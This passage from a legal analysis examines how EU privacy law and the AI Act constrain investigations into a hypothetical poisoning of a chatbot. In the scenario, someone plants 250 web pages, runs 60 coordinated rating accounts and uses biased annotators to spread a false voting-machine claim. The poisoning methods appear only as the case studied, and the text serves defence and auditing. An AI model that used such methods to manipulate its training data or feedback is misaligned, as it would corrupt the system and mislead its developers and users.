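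The best solution is to tell all users in advance. A notice could explain that the developer compares ratings, account creation dates and IP addresses to detect coordinated manipulation. It needn't describe the exact thresholds or announce each investigation. The notice would also help bring these checks within users' reasonable expectations. The platform could include a similar notice in annotators' terms of work.

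National law may help a developer that failed to give notice. Article 23 lets EU countries restrict notice and other rights where this is necessary and proportionate for certain aims. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 does so for detecting crime and for legal claims, including prospective ones. But the developer can't rely on these restrictions merely because telling users would be inconvenient.

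A suspect may also find out about the investigation by asking for a copy of their data under Article 15. A standard answer containing the account's ratings and login records wouldn't reveal much, but the investigator's note would. The developer would need to show that disclosing the note would harm other people's rights, or that a national restriction applies, to withhold it.

### If a suspect objects

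Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons relating to their particular situation. The developer must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It can't rely only on the assessment it wrote at the start, because it has to respond to the individual's reasons.

Suppose one of the 60 users objects and says the account belongs to a journalist who was testing the chatbot. The developer should weigh that explanation against its evidence on that account. If the only evidence is a thumbs-up, the developer should stop tracing the account. If the account shares its IP address and creation time with 19 others that gave identical ratings, the developer has a much better reason to continue.

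A person who objects to being traced can ask the organisation to restrict the processing of their data under Article 18 while it considers the objection. The organisation may still store the data, so a manipulator can't use an objection to force immediate deletion. But it generally can't continue analysing the data unless it needs to for legal claims or to protect someone else's rights. A campaign that sent 60 objections at once could delay an investigation considerably.

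### The proposed article on AI

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR on legitimate interest and AI. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that the proposal recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test. Controllers would also have had to provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

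The Council of the EU initially rejected the idea. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed adding it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This went further than the EDPB and the EDPS, which had supported the article provided it included safeguards, as Agence Europe also reported.

Within weeks, a text of 21 May again suggested that AI systems could rely on legitimate interest, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. In June, however, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said that the separate article was gone and that most of what remained of the data reforms had moved to recitals and EDPB guidance. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but don't bind them. At the end of June, the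 Council postponed a decision after a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

In September, a leaked text from the Irish presidency of the Council contained a new Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions, urged governments to reject it. The Council adopted the article as part of its negotiating position on 21 October.

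### Does the balancing test survive?

Accounts of Article 88bis differ on whether companies would still have to show that their interest outweighs people's rights. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that they would not, because the article would automatically make processing "in the context of AI" lawful.

By contrast, Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the same text as keeping the balancing test, because the article allows processing on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which includes that test. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, with a right to object.

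The balancing test probably still applies. One of noyb's own arguments supports this, because noyb dismisses the article's reference to Article 21 as unnecessary, since the right to object would apply anyway. That right requires the controller to weigh its grounds against the person's interests, which would be odd if the law had already decided that the AI company's interests prevail in every case.

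The concern behind noyb's reading is still reasonable. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a statement by a network of digital rights groups, warned in March that such an article could create a presumption in favour of large-scale data reuse. A regulator might also hesitate to rule against an interest that the legislature had specifically recognised. Supporters see that recognition as the article's main benefit. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, credits the Commission's version with removing legal uncertainty that had held back AI development in Europe. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* expects that version to change little in practice, because companies can already rely on legitimate interest and the result would still vary from case to case.

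The Council's position isn't law, and the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Opposition has continued since October. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported on 26 November that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI without consent. The GDPR already permits this in some cases, so the respondents may be uneasy about existing practice as well as the amendment.

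### Would it cover an audit?

Cornelißen's account of Article 88bis refers to the "development and operation" of an AI system or model. Removing the 250 pages and retraining would be part of development, and finding out why a released chatbot makes a false claim would be part of operation. Analysing coded ratings could fit under either. Disciplining an annotator looks more like managing workers, and identifying a blogger for a lawsuit has little to do with running a chatbot. A court that read "in the context of" broadly could still include both.

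If the balancing test still applies, being covered by the article would help the developer only a little, because it would strengthen the claim to a legitimate interest, which is already the easiest condition to meet. The developer would still have to show why it needed to identify the person behind a particular account.

Under the Commission's version, covering audits could make an investigation harder, because if the unconditional right to object applied, someone who had planted data could, without giving a reason, stop the developer from examining their records. The Council's version refers to the existing right under Article 21, which lets the developer continue if it has compelling grounds. Legislators who want an unconditional right to object to training could avoid the problem by excluding security investigations from that right.

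The article may not help an outside auditor, because a university that examines someone else's chatbot neither develops nor operates it. Another part of the Council's position, the proposed Article 25a, might help more. As Cornelißen describes it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that can't identify the people it concerns. A university that received coded ratings without the key might then need no legitimate interest to study them, unless it passed them to someone who could identify the users.

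## What if the trail leads to political opinions or suspected crimes?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions unless one of the article's own exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. Article 10 separately restricts the processing of data about criminal offences. An investigation into political manipulation can easily involve both kinds of data.

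An investigation of the voting-machine claim can reveal people's politics, even though the investigators don't need to know how anyone votes. If one party's supporters are much more likely than others to think voting machines are rigged, a list of 60 users who approved of the claim is also a rough list of people with a certain political outlook. Checking whether the accounts act together can mean looking at what else they approved, which makes the list more precise. Comparing an annotator's rankings across subjects can also reveal that worker's politics to the developer, because someone who errs only on voting machines may sincerely believe the claim.

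### How little it takes to reveal an opinion

Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" political opinions, and the Court of Justice reads that word broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data, because a reader can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. By the same reasoning, Article 9(1) also covers ratings from which an investigator can deduce a user's politics.

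Later judgments went further. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that the prohibition can apply to online pharmacy orders that reveal something about the customer's health only with a certain probability. An investigator who wrongly marks a user as a party's supporter has therefore still processed special category data.

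Almost anything people read reveals a little about their politics, so there must be a limit to what Article 9 covers. A regulator might not count one thumbs-up on an answer about a company's court record, because it is weak evidence of the rater's politics. A note that "these 20 accounts promote party X" is a much clearer case. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, but the European Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal in November 2025.

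### Which exceptions could an investigator use?

The developer needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) in addition to its legal basis under Article 6, as the EDPB notes in its draft web-scraping guidelines. The first exception, explicit consent, is no more useful here than ordinary consent.

The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves covers many of the 250 pages. Someone who publishes a signed article about rigged elections has made that opinion public. The exception doesn't cover a neighbour whose views the article describes, because the neighbour didn't publish them. It also doesn't cover the writer of an anonymous blog once the investigator works out who that is, because the writer published the opinion without the name. The 60 users are in a different position because a thumbs-up in a private chat goes only to the developer. In *Meta*, the Court held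 that clicking a "like" button makes data manifestly public only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people.

The exception for legal claims is more useful for those accounts. It covers processing necessary to establish, exercise or defend a claim, so the developer could analyse the ratings if the voting-machine maker sued it. The claim has to be reasonably concrete, though, because a developer that invoked the exception for every unusual pattern would in effect escape the prohibition. Oddly, a developer preparing for court may look more closely at people's politics than one that only wants to repair its chatbot.

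Another exception covers processing in the substantial public interest, but only where an EU or national law provides for it. Protecting elections may be such an interest, but a company can't invoke the exception by declaring its own investigation to be in the public interest. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows political parties and candidates to compile data on people's political opinions during electoral activities, which doesn't help a chatbot developer.

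The research exception also needs a basis in EU or national law and the safeguards in Article 89(1). A university studying manipulation could probably use it in Ireland, where the 2018 Act allows research on special categories of personal data. The developer's security team usually couldn't, because its work wouldn't count as research.

Without a lawsuit or a research project, the developer has no obvious exception that would let it study the 60 users' politically revealing ratings or test whether an annotator's errors follow a political pattern. It can still discard a batch of ratings because they arrived in a suspicious way, as long as this doesn't require sorting people by opinion.

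### When does a suspicion concern a crime?

Article 10 restricts the processing of data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". A private company may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Whether Article 10 applies to an audit therefore depends largely on whether planting data is an offence, and on whether an unproven suspicion counts as data relating to an offence.

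Planting data often isn't a crime. Publishing a false story on one's own website is usually a matter for the civil courts, although some EU countries still have criminal defamation laws. Opening 20 accounts to approve one's own story breaks the developer's terms of use but is seldom an offence in itself. An annotator who ranks badly has at most broken a contract, unless somebody paid for the false rankings, which could be fraud or bribery. However, EU law requires every member country to make it a crime to break into a server to alter a dataset.

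The Court held in *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019) that information about a criminal investigation or trial falls under the rule that is now Article 10, even if the person was never convicted. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points (C-439/19), it added that a country can't avoid Article 10 by classing an offence as administrative, because the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty also matter. Neither case involved a private suspicion that nobody had reported to the authorities, and the Court doesn't appear to have decided whether Article 10 covers one.

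It is safer to assume that Article 10 applies once investigators write a note accusing an identifiable person of conduct that would be a crime. "The holder of account 4 hacked our server" concerns an offence, while "Accounts 4 to 23 were created within an hour and share an IP address" only describes accounts. A detailed description of a break-in concerns an offence even if it never uses the word "crime", but careful wording does stop investigators from turning an ordinary breach of the terms of use into a criminal allegation. The developer can report a real break-in to the police, and Ireland's 2018 Act also lets it process data about offences for legal advice and for legal claims, including prospective claims.

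### Leniency for sensitive data collected by accident

On a strict reading of Article 9, developers could hardly crawl the web at all. The Court held in *Meta* that if a company collects a dataset in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest, the prohibition covers the whole operation even if only one item is sensitive. Any crawl of 3 billion documents will contain political opinions, including some held by people who never made them public.

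*GC and Others* offers a solution. Four people had asked Google to remove links from search results for their names. The linked pages covered matters such as a politician's alleged affair, the Church of Scientology and a conviction for sexual assaults on children. The Court held that search engines have no exemption from Articles 9 and 10. But it applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google had to check a page when the person concerned asked, rather than check the whole web in advance.

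The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training, case by case, if four conditions hold. The scraping must resemble what a search engine does in relevant ways. Any processing of special categories of data must be incidental, residual and unintentional. It must be difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data the collection contains. The developer must take measures to keep that data from spreading, including filters before the crawl, tests of whether the model can leak the data, and filters on the model's answers. The developer must also delete sensitive data immediately after collection or as soon as it is identified.

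Suppose an auditor now searches the stored crawl for pages saying that voting machines are rigged. The EDPB's draft doesn't discuss audits, but its conditions can be applied one at a time:

1. **Resemblance to a search engine.** The auditor types in a query and gets back a list of pages, so there is some resemblance. But a search engine answers other people's queries, while the auditor chooses the query and builds a case file from the results. That is closer to being the user of a search engine.
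2. **Incidental and residual data.** The EDPB defines these as data that the developer has no intention of processing but ends up with despite its precautions. An auditor who searches for political content intends to find it. The auditor could reply that the target is a false statement about a company and that people's opinions are a by-product. This is plausible for a search that looks for one copied sentence, and much less so for one that looks for everyone who distrusts elections.
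3. **Difficulty of telling what is there.** Nobody can read 3 billion documents, but an auditor can read 250 pages in a few days and will then know which of them reveal somebody's politics.
4. **Deletion.** The auditor wants to keep the pages as evidence, and the EDPB wants the developer to delete the sensitive data as soon as it finds them.

The leniency therefore doesn't cover the deliberate search. Even if the auditor wins the argument about intention, the search still fails the third and fourth conditions. It can still be lawful, but only if one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) applies, as is often the case for signed public articles.

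The duty to delete also applies to the developer's original dataset. Once the audit identifies the pages that contain political opinions, the developer can no longer say it didn't know about them, and it has to delete those that no exception covers. The developer wants the 250 pages out of the training data for the repair anyway, and it can keep the fingerprints and crawl dates. But deleting the pages can destroy evidence of who was responsible, and the duty gives a developer some reason not to look. The EDPB weakens that incentive by expecting developers to verify regularly that their filters work, so a developer that never looks can also be at fault.

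### Can the auditor search for coordination instead?

An auditor could reply that none of this matters, because an investigation can look for rare, politically neutral traces that accounts share, such as a creation time or an IP address, rather than for opinions. A program could scan all the feedback logs for groups of accounts that behave alike, whatever they were rating, and would flag a campaign for a shampoo brand as readily as one about elections.

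This is a good reply for the scan. The program doesn't need political search terms, and any political opinions in the logs are there by accident. A developer could reasonably argue that this processing is incidental in the EDPB's sense, although that would stretch guidance about web scraping to cover the developer's own users' records. The EDPB warns that *GC and Others* isn't a general exemption and is relevant only to similar activities in similar circumstances.

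The scan covers every user rather than only the few hundred who rated answers about voting machines, which is harder to justify under the data minimisation principle. But starting from those few hundred would raise a problem under Article 9, because the developer would be selecting people by their reaction to a political claim. Using coded accounts and only a few fields makes the wider scan easier to defend.

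The reply gets weaker once the scan has found something. Somebody has to check what a group of accounts was promoting, at least to rule out an innocent explanation such as a school class doing homework. If the group was promoting the voting-machine claim, the investigator now has a list of accounts with an apparent political leaning. Under *OT* and *Meta*, starting from IP addresses doesn't change the legal status of that list.

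It might help if the accounts are fake. If one contractor runs all 20 for money, their ratings reveal a business arrangement and little about the contractor's beliefs. But the investigator can't know this at the start, and the people the scan flags by mistake will tend to be sincere believers, such as members of a campaign group who all followed the same link. Article 9 is meant to protect these people.

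So the auditor should search for coordination first, then have someone look at the political content of only those groups that pass a strict threshold. That person can report "coordinated" or "not coordinated" without recording which side the accounts were on. This minimizes the political data, but the check still needs a legal exception.

### The EU DisinfoLab case

EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based organisation that studies disinformation, also started by looking into suspicious activity and ended up labelling accounts by their politics. In July 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that Alexandre Benalla, a security aide to President Macron, had beaten a protester. EU DisinfoLab studied whether a small number of very active accounts produced much of the heavy Twitter traffic about the affair, and where those accounts stood politically. When critics attacked the study's methods, the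 organisation and one of its researchers put the underlying data online. The files covered more than 55,000 accounts, over 3,300 of them sorted by political leaning. Some entries also revealed people's religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation.

Complaints followed in France and Belgium. In decision 13/2022, of January 2022, the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined the organisation €2,700 and the researcher €1,200. It held that the GDPR protects what people post publicly on social media. It accepted that the authors could carry out the study itself without asking for consent or informing every user individually, because the law protects journalism and freedom of expression. It objected mainly that they had released the raw data without pseudonymising it, which exposed people to discrimination and reputational damage. The organisation had also failed to publish a privacy policy, assess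 the risks beforehand or keep a proper record of its processing.

Most of what the authority wanted was ordinary good practice. The authors could have published the totals, replaced the account names with codes and let other researchers check the original files under a confidentiality agreement. They should have written the risk assessment before they collected the tweets, and put a general notice on their website.

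The fines were small, and the decision is fairly encouraging for outside researchers who publish their findings. It is less encouraging for developers, because a company that investigates its own users in private and publishes nothing can hardly call the work journalism, so it couldn't use the argument that helped the Benalla study. The decision also doesn't bind the Irish regulator.

### The proposed exception for residual data

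The Digital Omnibus would write the leniency for accidental data into law. In it, the Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the exception would apply only where the developer doesn't aim to process special categories of data but some remain anyway. In another note to the Council, the presidency then suggested expressly limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, a phrase the EDPB also uses.

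A draft from the first half of 2026 was stricter. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the draft excluded data collected through prompts, the text users type into a chatbot. If erasing sensitive data was impossible or took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer would have had to protect the data against "any further processing". Taken literally, that would have stopped an auditor from searching the data. By June, Denmark was complaining in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification left for AI, partly because of the changes to this exception.

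The exception is part of the negotiating position of 21 October 2026, which also contains Article 88bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. According to Cornelißen's summary, sensitive data may be in the training set only incidentally and as a residue, and a company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

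This would change little for an auditor. A deliberate search for political content would fall outside the exception, as it does under the EDPB's draft. The rule about third parties could even make access harder, because an outside auditor is a third party unless it works on the developer's instructions. A developer that couldn't remove the sensitive data would then have a legal reason to refuse the auditor access to that data.

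### An exception for bias, but not for poisoning

EU law already allows developers to use sensitive data in some cases to repair an AI system. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool has to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool rejects more people from one ethnic group. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a to permit this kind of check. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports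 that the Council restored the "strictly necessary" standard during negotiations.

Six conditions apply. Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, must be inadequate for the task. The provider must limit reuse of the sensitive data, pseudonymise them, control and document access, and let no other party see them. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

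Article 4a might help in some cases because poisoning can cause bias, though the article doesn't mention poisoning, manipulation or provenance. If someone planted pages that taught a chatbot to disparage an ethnic minority, the developer could use data about ethnicity to measure the bias and check that it had been corrected. It couldn't use the article to find out who planted the pages, because that neither detects nor corrects a bias. The article is harder to apply to the false claim about the voting-machine maker. That claim is unfair to a company but isn't discrimination, so the developer would have to argue that it harms voters' fundamental rights.

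Even where the article applies, it wouldn't help an outside auditor, because of the ban on access by other parties. The permission also doesn't cover suspected crimes, because the AI Act defines special categories by reference to Article 9 of the GDPR and leaves out Article 10.

### Should the law add one?

The first argument for an equivalent exception is consistency. Biased data and poisoned data are both defects in a training set, and finding either may require the developer to look at a sensitive characteristic. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning, so it seems odd to allow developers to use sensitive data to correct bias but not poisoning. The present exceptions also favour the wrong developers, because a company that waits until somebody sues can examine its users' ratings more freely than one that tries to fix the problem early.

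However, a bias test compares groups, so the developer can finish it without drawing a conclusion about any individual. An investigation into planted data sorts individuals into suspects and others, partly by their political views if the planted data are political. A company with permission to do this could end up holding files on its users' politics, and it could easily label campaigns it dislikes as "manipulation". Latvia raised a broader objection to special rules for AI in its comments to the Council of the EU on the residual-data exception, warning that an exception for a single technology could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and fragment the law. An exception for poisoned training data would be narrower still, and social networks that investigate the same campaigns could fairly ask why they don't have one.

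The case for allowing these checks is reasonably strong for detecting and repairing manipulation, but weak for identifying people. Legislators could let developers check coded data for coordinated manipulation where strictly necessary, and forbid them to use the results against anyone without a separate exception. Legislators would also have to depart from Article 4a on two points. An outside auditor would need access to the data, under a duty of confidentiality, because otherwise only the developer could check its work. The deletion rule would need to leave the people affected time to challenge the findings, which they can't do if the evidence is deleted as soon as the developer has retrained the model.

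## What must developers document, and what may outsiders inspect?

An outside auditor can examine only what a developer has recorded and is willing, or legally obliged, to show. The AI Act requires developers to document where their training data came from, but most of the required records describe whole datasets. In the voting-machine case, those records would show that the developer had crawled the web and collected users' feedback, but would include almost nothing about the 250 pages, the 60 accounts or the 3 annotators.

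### What the AI Act requires

The most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps diagnose patients. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, Article 10 requires procedures covering how the developer collected its data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Annex IV requires a written description of the datasets' provenance and of how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. Article 18 requires the developer to keep this description for 10 years after release, but not the datasets, so a developer can't cite it to justify storing feedback logs for that long.

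Article 15 directly addresses poisoning by requiring measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate the training data. It doesn't specify any records that developers must keep, although a developer would struggle to respond to an attack without knowing who supplied which data.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its developer later changes it significantly. The voting-machine chatbot probably wouldn't be high-risk anyway, because the Act's list includes systems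 intended to influence how people vote, and a general chatbot that repeats a falsehood about an election isn't intended for that.

Article 53, on general-purpose AI models, covers the chatbot's underlying model and has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Annex XI requires developers to document the type and provenance of the training data, the number of data points, how they obtained and filtered the data, and how they detect unsuitable sources. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

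Every developer of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, must also publish a summary of its training content. Anthropic has published one for Claude Opus 5. The Commission's July 2025 template calls for the main public datasets, the names of the developer's crawlers and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. If the 40 suspect sites contributed little besides the 250 pages, they would probably fall below the cut-off. They would appear in the searchable list of all scraped addresses that the EDPB's draft guidelines recommend, but that list isn't compulsory.

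The Commission also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show that they comply with Article 53. Its documentation form divides data into broad types, such as crawled pages, licensed datasets, user data and AI-generated data. Developers that sign this part of the code agree to keep the form for 10 years.

| Duty | Applies from | Level of detail | Does it identify people? |
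|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 and Annex IV (high-risk) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Origin, original purpose, selection and labelling of datasets | Rarely, unless an individual supplied a dataset |
| Article 15 (high-risk) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against poisoning; no fixed record | Depends on the measure |
| Article 53 and Annex XI (general-purpose) | August 2025 | Types of data, amounts, sources and filtering | No |
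| Public summary | August 2025 | Main datasets and largest domains | Only if a domain bears someone's name |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | A standard form covering each type of data | No |

Article 53 therefore gives a developer little reason to keep records that would help trace a campaign. Two developers could submit equally good documentation even if one could find all 250 pages within a minute and the other had deleted its crawl.

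### Is documentation a "legal obligation" under the GDPR?

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, the GDPR still applies to personal data that developers process to comply with the Act, apart from special rules such as the one on detecting bias. A developer therefore can't justify keeping users' names simply by saying that the AI Act requires records. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, notes that the two laws overlap and sometimes conflict because one regulates product safety and the other protects fundamental rights.

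The GDPR itself, however, allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation (Article 6(1)(c)). The obligation must come from EU or national law, and the AI Act is EU law. This basis would suit a developer better than legitimate interest, because it requires no balancing test and suspects can't object under Article 21. The developer could also refuse to erase data it needed to meet the obligation.

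No court or regulator appears to have decided whether the AI Act's documentation duties qualify as a legal obligation under the GDPR. The closest guidance concerns Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to protect children but largely lets them choose how. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that Article 28 can qualify, provided the platform demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. But they also say platforms should avoid age checks that would unambiguously identify users, and should not permanently store users' ages on the basis of Article 28 alone.

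By analogy, a broadly worded duty in the AI Act could justify some processing of personal data, but only as much as the duty requires. Annex XI would justify very little, because a developer can write "feedback from consumer accounts" without keeping any account numbers. Article 10 might justify recording the name of a photographer who supplied a dataset, because the photographer is the dataset's origin.

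The best argument relies on Article 15. From August 2028, the developer of a hospital's diagnostic system could argue that the article requires it to compare contributors' records to detect data poisoning. Coded contributor numbers would usually be enough for that, so the obligation wouldn't cover names until the developer had to act against someone.

The chatbot's developer can't use Article 15, because its system isn't high-risk. If its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. A campaign to mislead voters through a widely used chatbot might be a systemic risk. But Article 55 doesn't mention contributors' records, so legitimate interest remains the safer basis for examining the 60 accounts.

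The EDPB and EDPS said in January 2026 that joint guidelines with the Commission on the two laws would follow later that year. In June, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. She doesn't list provenance, though it could come under accountability.

### What can the AI Office demand?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use Article 91 to demand a developer's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers aren't sufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access to the model through an API (an interface for other software) or by other technical means, including source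 code, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 74(12) gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems "full access" to training datasets, where relevant and as far as their tasks require. Article 92 doesn't mention training data, so for a general-purpose model the AI Office would have to request data as "additional information" under Article 91. The Office could probably get the 250 pages if it needed them to check whether the developer's documentation was accurate, but a developer could more reasonably resist a demand for the whole crawl.

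The July amendments gave the AI Office further powers over chatbots built by the same company as the underlying model. Under Article 75a, it can inspect the company's premises, appoint outside auditors and order the company to retain the data needed to check compliance. Such an order would suspend ordinary deletion and be a much clearer legal obligation under the GDPR than a general duty to document. But the powers exist to enforce the Act, which imposes few duties for a chatbot that isn't high-risk, beyond such things as telling users they are talking to an AI. A chatbot's false claim about a voting-machine maker doesn't necessarily breach any of those duties.

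Privacy law applies to the officials too. Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once it has served its purpose. An official checking whether the developer could detect coordinated ratings would therefore need the coded records but would seldom need the names.

### What can a privacy regulator demand?

Privacy regulators have broader access. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them carry out audits, enter premises and obtain all the personal data and information they need for their work. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, could therefore see the 60 users' names and IP addresses, and the developer couldn't refuse by citing those users' privacy.

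The regulator would be checking the developer, though, not the users. It would examine whether the developer could lawfully keep the IP addresses and had told users about the checks, and whether the investigator's notes were accurate. It might never find out who planted the claim, because that isn't its job.

Good provenance records help a developer in such an inspection. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, includes a section on good documentation and common pitfalls. Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help with accountability under the GDPR. The same records can also be evidence against the developer. A complete list of crawled addresses would show whether the developer had scraped sites that clearly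 objected, so a developer that had done this has a reason to keep its records vague.

### Private auditors

The law gives some private auditors access to training data. Governments authorise organisations called notified bodies to certify products, including certain high-risk AI systems. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, these bodies can get full access to the training datasets where relevant and necessary, and can sometimes examine the trained model too. Other private auditors see what their contracts allow.

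The contract also affects whether the auditor is a processor or a controller, which the EDPB would decide case by case. A processor may handle personal data only on the developer's documented instructions, and must return or delete it when the work ends. This role is convenient because the processor can rely on the developer's legal basis, but it fits badly with an independent audit. If an auditor acting as a processor noticed that one of the developer's employees had approved the 3 annotators' rankings, and the developer told it not to pursue this, the auditor would have to stop using the data.

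Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, an accounting firm that audits a company's books is a controller if it decides what data it needs and how long to keep them, but it may be a processor if the client gives detailed instructions. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor that chooses its own tests would usually be a controller. It would then need its own legal basis and would generally have to tell people that it holds their data, perhaps through a public notice. An independent auditor therefore has more duties under privacy law than one that follows the developer's instructions, but these duties are manageable. A developer that insists on a processor contract "for privacy reasons" may really want to control the audit.

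Proposals to audit leading AI companies call for much more access than most auditors have now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) recommends giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so that they can verify companies' safety and security claims. It describes assurance levels ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company.

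Much of the information auditors need isn't personal. To test a developer's claim that it can detect poisoned data, for example, an auditor could insert 250 harmless documents of its own into a copy of the dataset and see how many the developer finds. This test wouldn't expose any user or web author. It would be harder to establish whether the developer had ignored a real warning, because the auditor would need internal messages and case files that name people.

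### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in an American court in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors brought related claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs because these could show how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

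The parties also disagreed about how many logs the plaintiffs could see. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts the plaintiffs' first demand, in May 2025, at 1.4 billion conversations. By July they were asking for 120 million, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

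Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The National Law Review gives these reasons:

- **Relevance.** Conversations that don't reproduce any articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was lawful "fair use".
- **Safeguards.** The court had reduced tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the logs.
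- **No duty to choose the least burdensome method.** OpenAI had cited no authority that required the court to prefer a filtered search.
- **Weaker privacy interests than in a wiretap case.** OpenAI relied on a precedent about secretly recorded phone calls, but ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to the company voluntarily.

OpenAI complied. It says it removed or masked private information and set up access controls to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant data. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

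The court's decision to order the whole sample makes sense for an audit. As the National Law Review points out, a company that runs the search also controls the tools and the matching rules, so the other side can't check whether anything is missing. In the voting-machine case, an auditor who received only the 60 suspicious ratings couldn't tell whether honest users behaved the same way.

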